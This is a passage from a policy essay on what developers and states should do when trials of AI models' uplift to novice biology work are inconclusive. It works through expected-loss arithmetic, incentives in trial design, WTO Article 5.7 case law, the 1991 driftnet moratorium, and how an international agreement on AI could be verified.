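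This condition answers most of the objection about weak trials, but it also makes the two standards much more similar. In a trial with 870 people per arm and the expected success rate, the upper end of the interval is about 1.8 times the lower end, so if the lower end is at most 2, the upper end is at most about 3.6. A developer that continued after such a trial would have ruled out ratios above about 3.6, even though the rule does not require it to rule out any ratio.

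The condition has to apply to the finished trial, because a power calculation made beforehand can be as wrong as Active Site's was. A rule could allow a developer to continue without new safeguards only if the lower end of the interval is at or below 2 and the upper end is below 3.6. Active Site's result would meet both conditions, while the imagined result of 25 successes against 5 would fail the second. A developer whose trial failed only the second condition would have to add safeguards or run a larger trial.

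## Comparing the defaults by cost and incentive

Every default risks either stopping work on a harmless model or continuing work on a dangerous one. Rule writers can compare the defaults by estimating the loss from each mistake and multiplying it by the mistake's probability. Nobody has measured these losses, so the figures used here are invented. The arithmetic still shows which disagreements affect the choice of default.

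### Expected losses

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model has crossed the threshold. Let C be the cost of halting when it has not, and H the loss from continuing without new safeguards when it has. A correct choice counts as no loss. A halt is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C. Unprotected continuation is a mistake with probability p, so its expected loss is pH. The halt is better if (1 − p)C is less than pH, which is the case when

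p > C / (C + H).

If wrongly continuing is ten times as bad as wrongly halting, setting C to 1 and H to 10 gives a break-even probability of 1/11, or about 9%. A model that is probably harmless can therefore still be worth halting. Two people who agree completely about a trial can still disagree about the default because they estimate H differently.

The Active Site trial suggests that p is roughly 13% for T = 2. Its post-hoc estimate for a typical task was a ratio of 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The logarithms of the two ends are −0.30 and 0.96. If the logarithm of the true ratio follows a normal curve, the curve is centred on 0.33 and has a standard deviation of 1.26 / 3.92, or 0.32. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the centre, and about 13% of the curve lies beyond that point. The same curve gives an 85% chance that the models helped at all,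 close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues report from their full statistical model.

With p = 0.13, the expected loss is 0.87 for halting and 1.3 for continuing without safeguards. If safeguards remove 80% of the harm but add a loss of 0.2 whether or not the model is dangerous, the remaining expected harm is 0.13 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.26. The expected loss from continuing with safeguards is then 0.2 + 0.26 = 0.46, slightly more than half the expected loss from halting.

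The safeguards could be much less effective and still have a lower expected loss than the halt. If they remove a share e of the harm, the expected loss is 0.2 + 1.3(1 − e), which is below the halt's 0.87 as long as e is more than about 0.48, or roughly half the harm.

The 13% figure describes mid-2025 models on one set of laboratory tasks. It doesn't account for the possibility that those tasks were poor substitutes for the real work. For a 2026 model, p could be considerably higher, since newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the participants back.

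### Changing the numbers

The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Change | Halt | Continue unprotected | Continue with safeguards | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 1.30 | 0.46 | Safeguards |
| p = 7% | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.34 | Safeguards |
| p = 30% | 0.70 | 3.00 | 0.80 | Halt |
| H = 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.33 | Safeguards |
| H = 100 | 0.87 | 13.00 | 2.80 | Halt |
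| C = 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.30 | 0.46 | Halt, narrowly |
| Safeguards remove 40% of the harm | 0.87 | 1.30 | 0.98 | Halt |
| Safeguards cost 0.7 | 0.87 | 1.30 | 0.96 | Halt |

The 7% in the second row also comes from the Active Site trial. It results from applying the same method to the post-hoc estimate for the core sequence, a ratio of 1.32 with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. A developer without safeguards should halt if p is 13% and continue if it is 7%, so its decision would depend on which of the two analyses it used. A developer with safeguards available would make the same decision under either analysis.

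With the starting costs, safeguards have the lowest expected loss for any p between 2.5% and about 27%. Below 2.5%, the harm they prevent (8p) is less than the 0.2 they add to the loss. Above 27%, the harm they fail to prevent makes a halt better. If the upper end of a 95% interval is exactly at T, and we read the interval as having a 95% chance of containing the true ratio, the chance that the true ratio exceeds T is also roughly 2.5%. These invented costs therefore happen to fit a rule-out standard with safeguards as its default.

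The same reading shows when each standard would make sense if the only choices were halting and unprotected continuation. A rule-out standard halts unless p is below about 2.5%, which is right if H is 39 times C. A rule-in standard halts only if p is above about 97.5%, which is right if C is 39 times H. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) describes the same link for ordinary significance tests. In some problems, a test at the level 1/(K + 1) is the best choice when one kind of error is K times as bad as the other, so the usual 5% level fits an error that is 19 times as bad. Few people would claim that a needless pause is 39 times as bad as giving unprotected access to a model that doubles novices' success, so the rule-in standard needs another defence, such as the argument that nearly every product would fail a rule-out test.

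H is the hardest number to estimate, and the comparison depends heavily on it. If H is 100, the safeguards must remove about 95% of the harm to beat a halt. For a pandemic weapon, someone could reasonably argue for an H of 100 or far more, because the weapon would kill many people and the halt might last only six months. But H must also include the chance that someone uses the model for an attack and succeeds, which may be very small. People who agree on how bad a pandemic would be can therefore still disagree about H by a factor of 100.

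H also depends on what the halt would stop. Suppose outsiders can gain access to a model still in training only by stealing its weights, and the chance of that is 1 in 20. H for continuing to train is then 0.5 instead of 10, and a training halt that cost 1 would be worthwhile only if p were above 0.67. If a developer publishes the weights, H stays high and e is close to zero, because users can remove most safeguards. Withholding the weights is then better than publishing them at p = 0.13. A single trial can therefore justify continuing to train a model, selling it with filters and keeping its weights private.

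A simple threshold also makes the calculation crude, because it treats all uplift below a doubling as harmless and all uplift above it as equally harmful. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, similarly criticizes hypothesis tests in medicine for controlling how often errors occur without accounting for how much harm each one does. If harm is instead proportional to the extra help and reaches 10 at a doubling, the average ratio of 1.42 implies an expected harm of 4.2 without safeguards. Under this assumption, the expected loss is about 1.04 with safeguards, and halting gives a loss of 1 in every case. Safeguards and halting are almost equal because small amounts of uplift now count as harm too.

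### What another trial is worth

More evidence is valuable only if it could change what the developer does. With the starting costs, the best action before a new trial is to continue with safeguards, which has an expected loss of 0.46. If researchers could discover the truth immediately and for free, the developer would halt a dangerous model and drop the safeguards on a harmless one, and the loss would be zero. So no trial, however large, can be worth more than 0.46. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls this upper limit the expected value of perfect information, and the value of a particular dataset the expected value of sample information.

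The second of these values can be calculated for the trial of about 920 people discussed earlier. That trial had an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate if the model made no difference, and a 2.5% chance of wrongly ruling it out if the model exactly doubled the rate. Suppose these are the only two possibilities and p is 0.13. The trial then clears the model about 70% of the time, which lowers p to 0.5%, so the developer can drop the safeguards. In the other 30% of cases, p rises to 42% and a halt becomes the best choice. Because either result would change the action, the expected loss falls from 0.46 to about 0.21. The trial is worth about 0.25, before subtracting its cost.

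The trial is worth much less if a model below the threshold still gives some help. With a true ratio of 1.32, the same trial would clear the model only 43% of the time. Failing to clear it would therefore be weaker evidence of danger and would raise p only to about 20%, so the developer would keep the safeguards it already had. The trial would be worth about 0.05, all of it from cases in which the developer could remove the safeguards.

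Delay reduces these values further. Suppose people use a model for a year before a better one replaces it, its costs and harms are spread evenly over the year, and the trial takes eight months. Only a third of the gain remains, so 0.25 becomes 0.08 and 0.05 becomes less than 0.02. Continuing without safeguards during those eight months adds about 0.56 to the expected loss, more than the trial could save even under the favourable assumptions. A rule that requires another trial should therefore require safeguards from the start.

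Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) calculated the same trade-off for tests of a hypothetical toxic chemical in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*. They compared a quick test that takes one year with a more precise one that takes five. In one example, a regulator acts only if the whole range of plausible risks lies above a target. If both tests gave results immediately, the precise test would be worth $36.7 billion and the quick one $31.4 billion. Counting the harm during the wait reduces these values to $23.1 billion and $28.9 billion, so the quick test is worth more. Even so, the quick test gave this regulator enough evidence to decide in only 5.7% of cases, compared with 18.8% for the precise test.

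They also considered a regulator who balances costs and benefits and can act immediately on existing evidence. For that regulator, waiting for the slow test raised expected costs by about $2.3 billion in the same example. Waiting never had a negative value for the regulator with the target, because that regulator would have done nothing without the test. After an inconclusive uplift trial, a developer can usually add safeguards immediately, so waiting for more data may be worse than acting now, even though it seems harmless when compared with doing nothing.

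### When nobody agrees on p

People can often agree on a default without agreeing on an exact probability. With the starting costs, someone who puts p at 5% and someone who puts it at 25% should both want safeguards, because both figures lie between 2.5% and 27%. Their disagreement matters only if one of those limits falls between their estimates. A panel could therefore vote on which range p falls in, which should be easier than agreeing on a number.

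Sometimes even a range of probabilities cannot be justified, because a new model has had no relevant trial or experts have no credible basis for any probability. Economists call this ambiguity. One of the two ways Manski describes of choosing without a probability is maximin, which picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of continuing is an attack. If an attack would be worse than a halt, maximin requires the halt, however unlikely the attack is. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, notes that a regulator who applied this rule to new drugs would never approve one, whatever the data.

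Manski prefers minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an action's result and the best result achievable by someone who knew the truth. With the starting costs, halting has a maximum regret of 1, if the model turns out to be harmless. Continuing without safeguards has a maximum regret of 10. Continuing with safeguards has a maximum of 2.2, if the model turns out to be dangerous (0.2 for the safeguards and 2 for the harm they fail to prevent).

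Minimax regret therefore favours the halt, although safeguards had the lower expected loss when p was 13%. For minimax regret to favour safeguards, they would have to remove more than 92% of the harm, compared with about 48% under expected loss. A developer that claims nobody can estimate the probability of danger thus makes its own safeguards harder to justify. But minimax regret ignores any evidence that danger is unlikely. Ignoring such evidence would be wasteful for the models of mid-2025, which have been through a trial, but it is more reasonable for a new model whose abilities are clearly different.

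Manski also shows that a planner can reduce the maximum regret by splitting a population between two treatments. The best share for each treatment is the maximum regret of the other divided by the sum of the two. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula for the resulting maximum regret, which is the product of the two regrets divided by their sum. For a halt and unprotected continuation, the best split assigns 10/11 to the halt and 1/11 to continuation, which lowers the maximum regret from 1 to 0.91. If continuation comes with safeguards, the best split withholds the model from two-thirds of users and gives the rest a protected version, with a maximum regret of about 0.73.

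A patient assigned to the cautious treatment usually can't get the other one, but an attacker refused access to a model will try to join the group that has it, so choosing users at random would work badly. Giving access only to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked should reduce the harm by more than the formula assumes. The developer can't restrict published weights to a chosen group, because anyone can download them.

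### How the default shapes the trial

The analysis so far takes p from the trial as given, but developers often design or pay for the trial, and they know in advance what each result will cost them. Their costs also differ from society's. Suppose a company would bear the whole cost of a needless halt but only 1% of the harm from an attack. With C = 1 and H = 10, its own H is 0.1, and a halt would be in its interest only if p were above 91%.

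The default determines which kind of trial suits such a company. Suppose it would lose $1 billion if it had to halt, and its model actually triples novices' success rate. If work continues after an inconclusive trial, a trial of Active Site's size has only about a 10% chance of showing that the ratio is above 2, so the expected loss is about $100 million. The trial of 1,740 people described earlier has an 80% chance, which raises the expected loss to $800 million. The company therefore expects to lose about $700 million less if it runs the small trial.

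If an inconclusive result means a halt, a company with a harmless model has an incentive to run a large trial. A trial of 920 people has an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, compared with roughly 20% for one of Active Site's size. With $1 billion at stake, the larger trial is worth about $600 million more to the company, far more than it should cost.

However, a halt default gives companies an incentive to produce a low and precise estimate, which may still be misleading. A company could choose a task so easy that most of the control arm succeeds, or give participants little training in how to use the model. A trial with thousands of volunteers would then produce a precise estimate that the model makes little difference. Companies have less incentive to distort a trial if an inconclusive result only requires safeguards, because a clearance then saves them the cost of the filters rather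 than the whole revenue from the model.

Under a halt default, a developer's rivals also gain when the result stays in doubt, so they can pay experts to criticise the tasks, the participants or the analysis. Some of the criticism may be correct, and a regulator will find it hard to separate from delaying tactics. Under a continuation default, a rival gains little from raising doubts, because it would need positive evidence of danger to stop the work.

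*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) models the same problem in drug approval, where a company knows whether its drug works and the regulator doesn't. The company pays for a trial only if the chance of approval multiplied by the profit is greater than the trial's cost. A regulator can deter companies with bad drugs by keeping a bad drug's chance of approval below the trial's cost divided by the profit. For an average late-stage drug trial, Tetenov estimates a cost of $119.2 million and a profit of $802 million, so a false approval rate of 14.9% would be low enough. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, which earn about 5.5 times as much, the rate would have to be 2.7%.

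*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval brings $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval brings $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million. Suppose companies then test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time. About 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective, even though only 5% of ineffective drugs pass.

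Uplift trials are cheap compared with the value of a leading model. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. If a clearance were worth $1 billion, a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing would be worth $25 million, so a company that knew its model was over the threshold would still expect to gain by running a trial. To deter it, the regulator would have to reduce that chance below 0.19% or make each attempt cost more than $25 million. This applies only if the company needs a clearance to continue. If work continues by default, a company with a dangerous model has no reason to run a trial.

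Bates and colleagues propose making the reward depend on the strength of the evidence. They measure this with an e-value, a score whose average is at most 1 if the product is bad. The regulator then caps the company's profit at the trial's cost multiplied by the score. A company that knows its product is bad has no financial incentive to run a trial, because on average it can't earn back more than it spent.

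In an uplift trial, the bad case is that the model doubles novices' success rate. In the simplified version of Wald's test described earlier, which treated the control rate as known, the Active Site data were about 13 times as likely if the models made no difference as if they doubled the rate. Used as an e-value, that ratio would have allowed a profit of only about $25 million. Earning $1 billion from a trial of the same cost would require an e-value above 500. On the same assumptions, about 280 people using a harmless model would typically be enough to reach that value. The scheme is therefore less demanding than it first appears, though regulators would probably find it easier to cap the number of users than the profit.

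Strict standards can also lead companies to abandon research too early. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research little by little and an evaluator who decides whether to approve the product. The company wants approval whatever the truth is, and it stops paying when success looks too distant. Because it ignores the value of the research to others, it stops earlier than is best for society, and a higher standard makes it stop even earlier. A developer that can simply keep its filters could likewise abandon an uplift trial that needs thousands of volunteers.

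In their model, the evaluator does best by committing in advance to a somewhat more lenient standard than it would otherwise insist on. Both sides are better off than without a commitment, because the company does more research and has a better chance of approval. This supports publishing the clearing limit before an uplift trial and keeping to it.

Henry and Ottaviani also find that, when research is expensive or delay is costly, society can be better off if the evaluator must decide on the evidence the company submits and can't ask for more. This supports limiting the number of repeat trials but not continuing by default, since the evaluator in their model still refuses a product when the evidence leaves its expected harm greater than its benefit. Their measure of social welfare also includes the company's profits and assumes that all other gains and losses fall on the evaluator, whereas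 the victims of an attack may have had no say in the decision.

### Rules that reward better trials

Requiring a minimum power can remove much of the reward for running a weak trial, but the usual 80% is only a convention. *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (2015) suggests a better basis: choosing a design that keeps the resulting decisions within a set distance of the best possible ones. Suppose a developer must halt unless the trial rules out a doubling of the success rate. A trial of Active Site's size would wrongly halt a harmless model about 79% of the time, for an average regret of 0.79. It would clear a model that exactly doubled the success rate 2.5% of the time, for an average regret of 0.25. A trial with 460 people in each arm would reduce the regret for the harmless model to 0.20 and leave the regret for the model that doubled the success rate unchanged.

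A rule could therefore require a trial large enough to keep both figures below 0.3, but it would also have to specify what counts as a harmless model. If the true ratio were 1.32, the average regret with 460 people per arm would still be 0.57, and reducing it to 0.20 would take about 1,120 per arm. For a ratio of 1.9, no realistic trial would be large enough. If a developer ran a smaller trial than the rule required, the result should not count towards clearance, and the developer should have to keep the safeguards or halt.

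A larger trial doesn't correct for biased tasks or poorly trained participants. Bates and colleagues assume that the company has no hidden way to influence the outcome, and Tetenov leaves open whether regulators should discourage some trial designs. Because the economic models don't solve this problem, the rule has to prevent the developer from controlling the design. An outside team should choose the tasks, recruit the participants and analyse the data, and its fee should not depend on the result. The developer would still have to supply a version of the model without filters and explain how to get the best results from it. Outsiders could check that advice by comparing it with the developer's guidance to paying customers.

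The funding can come from the developer or the government. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes a related model in which the regulator pays part of the experiments' cost. A subsidy would help small companies that can't afford a large trial. It would also make bluffing cheaper, so it should cover only one attempt.

Active Site's trial shows that strong protections against bias are practical. An independent statistician assigned participants using a program that drew on public random numbers at preregistered times, so nobody could repeat the draw to get more convenient groups. Two couriers who knew the assignments collected the samples but did not help judge them. Staff mixed samples from both arms before testing, so the order of arrival could not reveal a sample's arm. The advisory board, which included two funders, approved publication. A stricter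 rule would give companies with a stake in the result no vote on publication.

The researchers registered the trial before it began, but registered the detailed analysis plan after participants had started work. They did not yet know who had used the models, which is a good protection in ordinary research. But when a halt depends on the result, the plan should be complete before the first session, because researchers who know even the total number of successes could guess which analysis will give a wide or a narrow interval.

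The registered plan should include any statistical model that the rule will use to calculate p. Otherwise, a company with no safeguards could cite the 7% for the core sequence and continue, while a rival could cite the 13% for a typical task and demand a halt.

Registration can also limit disputes by rivals. The team could publish a general description of the design, show the sensitive details to vetted reviewers, and accept objections until a fixed date before the trial starts. Someone who thought the tasks were too easy would have to say so before knowing which side the result would help. After the deadline, critics could still report errors, fraud or departures from the plan, and an outside panel would decide whether these were serious enough to change the result.

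## Whether states would halt on inconclusive evidence

A developer can add filters on its own, but a halt that covers every leading developer requires rival governments to accept the same trial result, bear unequal burdens and check each other's compliance. Anthropic described part of this problem in February 2026, when it announced version 3.0 of its policy.

In 2023, Anthropic hoped that its thresholds would create agreement about risk. When a model reached one, Anthropic would introduce safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. Instead, some models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them. They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported didn't settle the question,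 partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It introduced safeguards for its own models anyway, but the uncertainty left it with "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

Anthropic needed only its own agreement to adopt the safeguards, and the burden was manageable. A government asked to halt its companies would give up far more on the same evidence, some of which would come from a rival state. If governments wait for the trial result before building support for a halt, they will probably fail to get it when the result is inconclusive, which is when the default is meant to apply.

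Ambiguity isn't the only obstacle to a halt. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, though it was explaining why it had weakened its own commitments. More alarming evidence has not produced a halt either. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes how fears grew in September 2026 after incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation to slow training. The American and Chinese governments still refused to slow AI that way.

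If governments agreed on the default in advance, they would only have to check whether the upper end of the interval is below T, which anyone with the counts can do. They would no longer have to decide whether an ambiguous result is worrying enough to justify a halt. A government could also halt without admitting that its company's model is dangerous, because the halt would follow from missing evidence.

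But governments would negotiate such a rule knowing that the country with the most capable models will probably face the first inconclusive result. Parties can also break promises when keeping them becomes burdensome. Anthropic put its default in writing but dropped it before the missing safeguards could force a halt. A treaty is harder to rewrite than a company's policy, but a state can leave it or dispute its meaning.

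### Provisional measures in trade law

International trade law already has a rule for incomplete evidence. The World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement covers measures that protect people, animals and plants from diseases, pests and unsafe food. Members may not maintain such measures without sufficient scientific evidence, but Article 5.7 lets them act provisionally on the information they have when the relevant evidence is insufficient. They must then seek the information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable period.

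The WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, applied these duties strictly in *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999). Japan required exporters to test a pest treatment separately on each variety of a fruit. The Appellate Body ruled that a country must meet all the conditions of Article 5.7, and that Japan had failed the last two. The information Japan had collected did not address whether differences between varieties made the treatment less effective, which was the main question. The Appellate Body also found that Japan had taken too long to review the requirement. Japan's duty to do so had begun only in January 1995, but the missing information was fairly easy to obtain.

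The ruling set no fixed period for a review; a reasonable period depends on the measure and on how hard the information is to get. For an uplift rule, that could mean a short deadline for a computer-based test and a longer one for a laboratory trial with 1,000 volunteers. A state that halted work and then funded research on some other question would fail the same legal test as Japan.

*Japan – Apples* (2003) clarified when the exception applies. Japan restricted imports of American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease, and banned fruit from any orchard with an outbreak within 500 metres. A WTO panel found plenty of high-quality evidence that the risk from the fruit was negligible. Japan replied that some uncertainty remained despite all the research. The Appellate Body rejected this argument because insufficient evidence and scientific uncertainty are "not interchangeable".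 Evidence is insufficient if it doesn't allow an adequate assessment of the risk. This can be true even after a great deal of research, if the results aren't reliable or conclusive. Prevost (2005) calls insufficient evidence the "trigger" for Article 5.7.

Under this distinction, the Active Site result would plausibly count as insufficient evidence about a doubling, as would a trial of an old model when the decision concerns a new one. But if a very large trial shows that the effect lies clearly between a rule's two boundaries, the evidence is sufficient and the state only has to decide what to do. By analogy with *Japan – Apples*, the state couldn't in that case keep a provisional halt in place by asking for more research.

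The Appellate Body rejected Japan's further argument that the United States had to disprove every possible route of infection, including unlikely and theoretical ones. It also refused to put Japan's reading of the science ahead of the views of independent experts. An agreement on AI would need both limits. Otherwise, a state that wanted its rival's halt to continue could keep suggesting new routes to a weapon, and each government could insist on its own interpretation of a trial.

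Article 5.7 works partly because a country can apply it alone, at its own border. Exporters who lose sales then have a strong incentive to complain if no review takes place. But the article permits precaution without requiring it. A halt agreement would require a state to restrict its own companies, so its government might prefer to judge the evidence sufficient.

Trade disputes are also slow compared with AI development. The apples case took well over a year to reach this ruling, and by then an AI developer would probably have replaced the model in question. Tribunals also depend on powerful states. In December 2019, the Appellate Body was left with too few members to hear new appeals, after the United States had blocked appointments.

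### The driftnet moratorium

States have come closer to halting by default in fishing. In the 1980s, more than a thousand vessels fished the high seas with driftnets, some over 48 kilometres long. The nets also caught dolphins, seabirds and turtles. UN General Assembly Resolution 44/225, *Large-scale pelagic driftnet fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1989), recommended moratoria on large-scale driftnets by 30 June 1992. States could avoid or lift the moratorium in a region if they took effective conservation measures based on "statistically sound analysis" carried out jointly by the countries concerned.

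This was a rule-out standard with a deadline. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Driftnet Fishing Issue Still Tangled* said the American draft "places the burden of proof on the driftnet fishermen". Japan and Taiwan had wanted several years of research before they would support a ban, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Drift-Net Fishing to Be Banned in S. Pacific*. Under the resolution, the research would proceed, but the moratorium would begin on time unless the research justified an exception. The fleets were to stop expanding immediately.

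Starting in the 1989 season, scientists from Japan, the United States and Canada collected evidence together aboard Japanese squid boats. An international group met in Canada in June 1991 to review the data, and the governments then disagreed about what it showed. Hatano (1991), in *Letter dated 14 November 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Japan*, reported that the scientists had found no adverse impact on the stocks of most species, though they wanted more data on some. According to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Korea Pressed to Ban Drift Nets* (1991), the US State Department emphasised that the same fishery had accidentally caught and killed more than 41 million animals.

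Both claims could be true, because a fishery can kill millions of animals without shrinking most populations. The 1989 resolution required measures to prevent "unacceptable impact", but did not specify whether to judge impact by the number of deaths or by the decline in stocks. It also named nobody to decide whether a region had met this condition, so better data could not settle a dispute about what the condition meant.

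The UN General Assembly settled the argument in December 1991 with resolution 46/215, *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources*. The resolution noted that some members had reviewed the data and "failed to conclude" that the practice had no adverse impact. It added that the evidence had not shown that the impact could be "fully prevented", although the 1989 condition did not include the word "fully". It called for a 50% cut in driftnet fishing by the end of June 1992 and a global moratorium by the end of that year, this time without a regional exception.

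Japan had objected that its opponents were abandoning an agreed test before the deadline. Its draft for the UN General Assembly would have reaffirmed the 1989 terms and asked for further study. Less than two weeks after Hatano's letter, however, Japan accepted the ban, even though its fishermen and squid processors estimated their losses at $770 million a year. New evidence is an unlikely explanation, because the scientific review had taken place months earlier. American pressure is a better one, since the Senate had approved a ban on marine products from countries that defied the 1989 resolution.

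The costs were unequal even among the fishing countries. A South Korean diplomat told the Los Angeles Times that Japan could convert its newer boats to other work, but South Korea's old ones were fit only for hauling garbage. Yet Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all agreed to comply, according to Associated Press' *U.N. Adopts Global Drift-Net Ban* (1991), although the resolution had no enforcement provision.

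The United States did some of the enforcement itself. Salem Press' *Great Events from History* describes a 1992 law that allowed sanctions and the denial of port privileges. In May 1993, the US Coast Guard boarded two Chinese vessels that were using driftnets 800 miles south of Alaska, the first documented violation. By then, very long driftnets had almost disappeared from the North Pacific.

Several parts of this arrangement would suit an uplift rule. A fixed deadline removes the incentive to delay research, and joint observers give both sides the same data. A ban on expansion limits the danger in the meantime with less disruption than a full halt. For AI, the equivalent might be to let existing services keep running but bar anyone from publishing the weights of a model that has not been cleared.

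The politics are much less similar. Most of the boats belonged to three fleets, all of which depended on trade with a country that was willing to punish them and had little to lose from the ban. The United States is a leading AI developer, and no other country has comparable power over it. Fishing boats are also visible from the air, and a country doesn't lose a military advantage by keeping its squid fleet in port.

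Given the change of terms in 1991, a state that accepts a conditional halt also has to worry that others will remove the condition once the halt is near. An agreement on uplift trials should therefore require every party's consent to change the threshold or any other term.

### Unequal costs

Two states can agree on the evidence and still want different defaults. In the earlier calculation, a 13% chance of danger was enough to make a halt better than unprotected continuation. But if the leading state would lose 3 instead of 1 from a needless halt, because its rival would catch up, and the harm is still 10, its break-even probability rises to 3/13, or about 23%. Since 13% is below that, it should refuse to halt.

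Both states would still do best with safeguards if the safeguards burdened them about equally. A default that requires safeguards is therefore easier for them to agree on than a halt. This advantage is smaller for a state whose developers publish their model weights, because safeguards might require it to stop publication altogether.

The leader's loss from halting also depends on what its rival does. If that loss falls from 3 back to 1 when both halt, the leader should accept a halt if it can verify that its rival has halted too, and otherwise reject it.

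A halt might shrink the leading country's advantage less than people often assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on the computing power used in training would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

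These estimates describe a hypothetical and concern general capability rather than biology. Still, they suggest that holding back release is the part of a halt that a leading state could most easily carry out alone, and it is also the part that most directly affects misuse. A long training halt would be harder to carry out alone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. A six-month halt over an uplift trial would be much shorter, but renewing it once would make it longer than the estimated lead.

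### What states would have to verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same, which makes unverified promises weak. States would need to check different things depending on the default action for inconclusive trials.

| Default | What a rival must check | Easier to check | Harder to check |
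|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | That the developer has stopped the listed activities | Public release and very large training runs | Small training runs and internal use |
| Continue with safeguards | That filters work and weights are secure | Filters on a public service | Security and unfiltered internal copies |
| Another trial | That the trial used the right model and was fair | Random assignment and scoring | Whether the developer has a stronger model |
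| Continue unless uplift is shown | That an adequate trial took place | The number of participants and successes | Whether the developer chose a trial likely to miss uplift |

The main advantage of a training halt is that large training runs are hard to hide. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group argue that training a model well beyond the current frontier takes hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A cheating state would have to pretend throughout that the chips were doing something else, such as answering customers' questions. The group concedes that a small model trained on a single computer may be impossible to detect. This matters for biology because a developer might improve an existing model's knowledge of the subject with a comparatively short run.

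The group's own proposal is a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years, in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. That could make a long halt easier to verify. But states couldn't introduce it quickly after an inconclusive trial and reverse it six months later, so they would need to have adopted it already, for other reasons.

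Safeguards are partly visible from outside. A foreign government can buy access to a public service and test whether its filters block dangerous requests. It can't see whether staff or officials use an unfiltered copy, but that matters less if the concern is help for novices, most of whom would use a public service. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stronger check, in which an international body would approve a filter, secure hardware would confirm that it was running, and the AI chips would not work without that confirmation. The report rates this check's feasibility as medium and puts it one to four years away. It also notes that countries could remove dangerous knowledge from training data fairly easily, but that rivals would find this harder to verify.

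Trials look easier to verify than either. Scientists from both countries could attend, as they did on the squid boats, and use public random numbers to assign participants to groups, as Active Site did. Participants could use the model through the developer's service, so the weights would never leave the developer's computers. Observers could record a digital fingerprint of the weights and have an inspector compare it with that of the model on sale. These checks would not reveal a better model that the developer had kept secret. The states would also have to trust each other's scientists with sensitive tasks and unfiltered answers, so they might prefer a neutral laboratory.

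Publishing weights is the easiest step to verify because the release is visible to everyone. A state could deny responsibility for a leak, but it couldn't hide a normal release. A ban on publishing uncleared weights is therefore a promising first rule for rival states. It covers the step that is hardest to undo, and it needs no inspectors in data centres.

### The position in early December 2026

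Diplomacy has produced channels for discussing danger, but apparently no rule for what states should do when the evidence is inconclusive. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from inside the industry and the first major appeal of the summer, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171.

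The statement calls for the ability to slow down but sets no threshold or standard of evidence for using it. It is mainly about AI that automates AI research, not biological uplift. The technical and governance tools it calls for are still relevant, because a policy of halting by default would need many of them for verification.

On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. NDTV Profit reported that it covers internal controls and outside auditors but can't be enforced in court. Auditors could check whether a company had followed its own rule for inconclusive trials, but the reported terms don't require companies to have such a rule.

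The United States and China had announced a dialogue a few days earlier. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which provide for an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The channel is useful once something has gone wrong, but an uplift trial with an unclear result is not an incident, and neither government has to report one.

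In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The exchange could cover how large a trial should be and what counts as an inconclusive result, but it would not commit either country to act on one.

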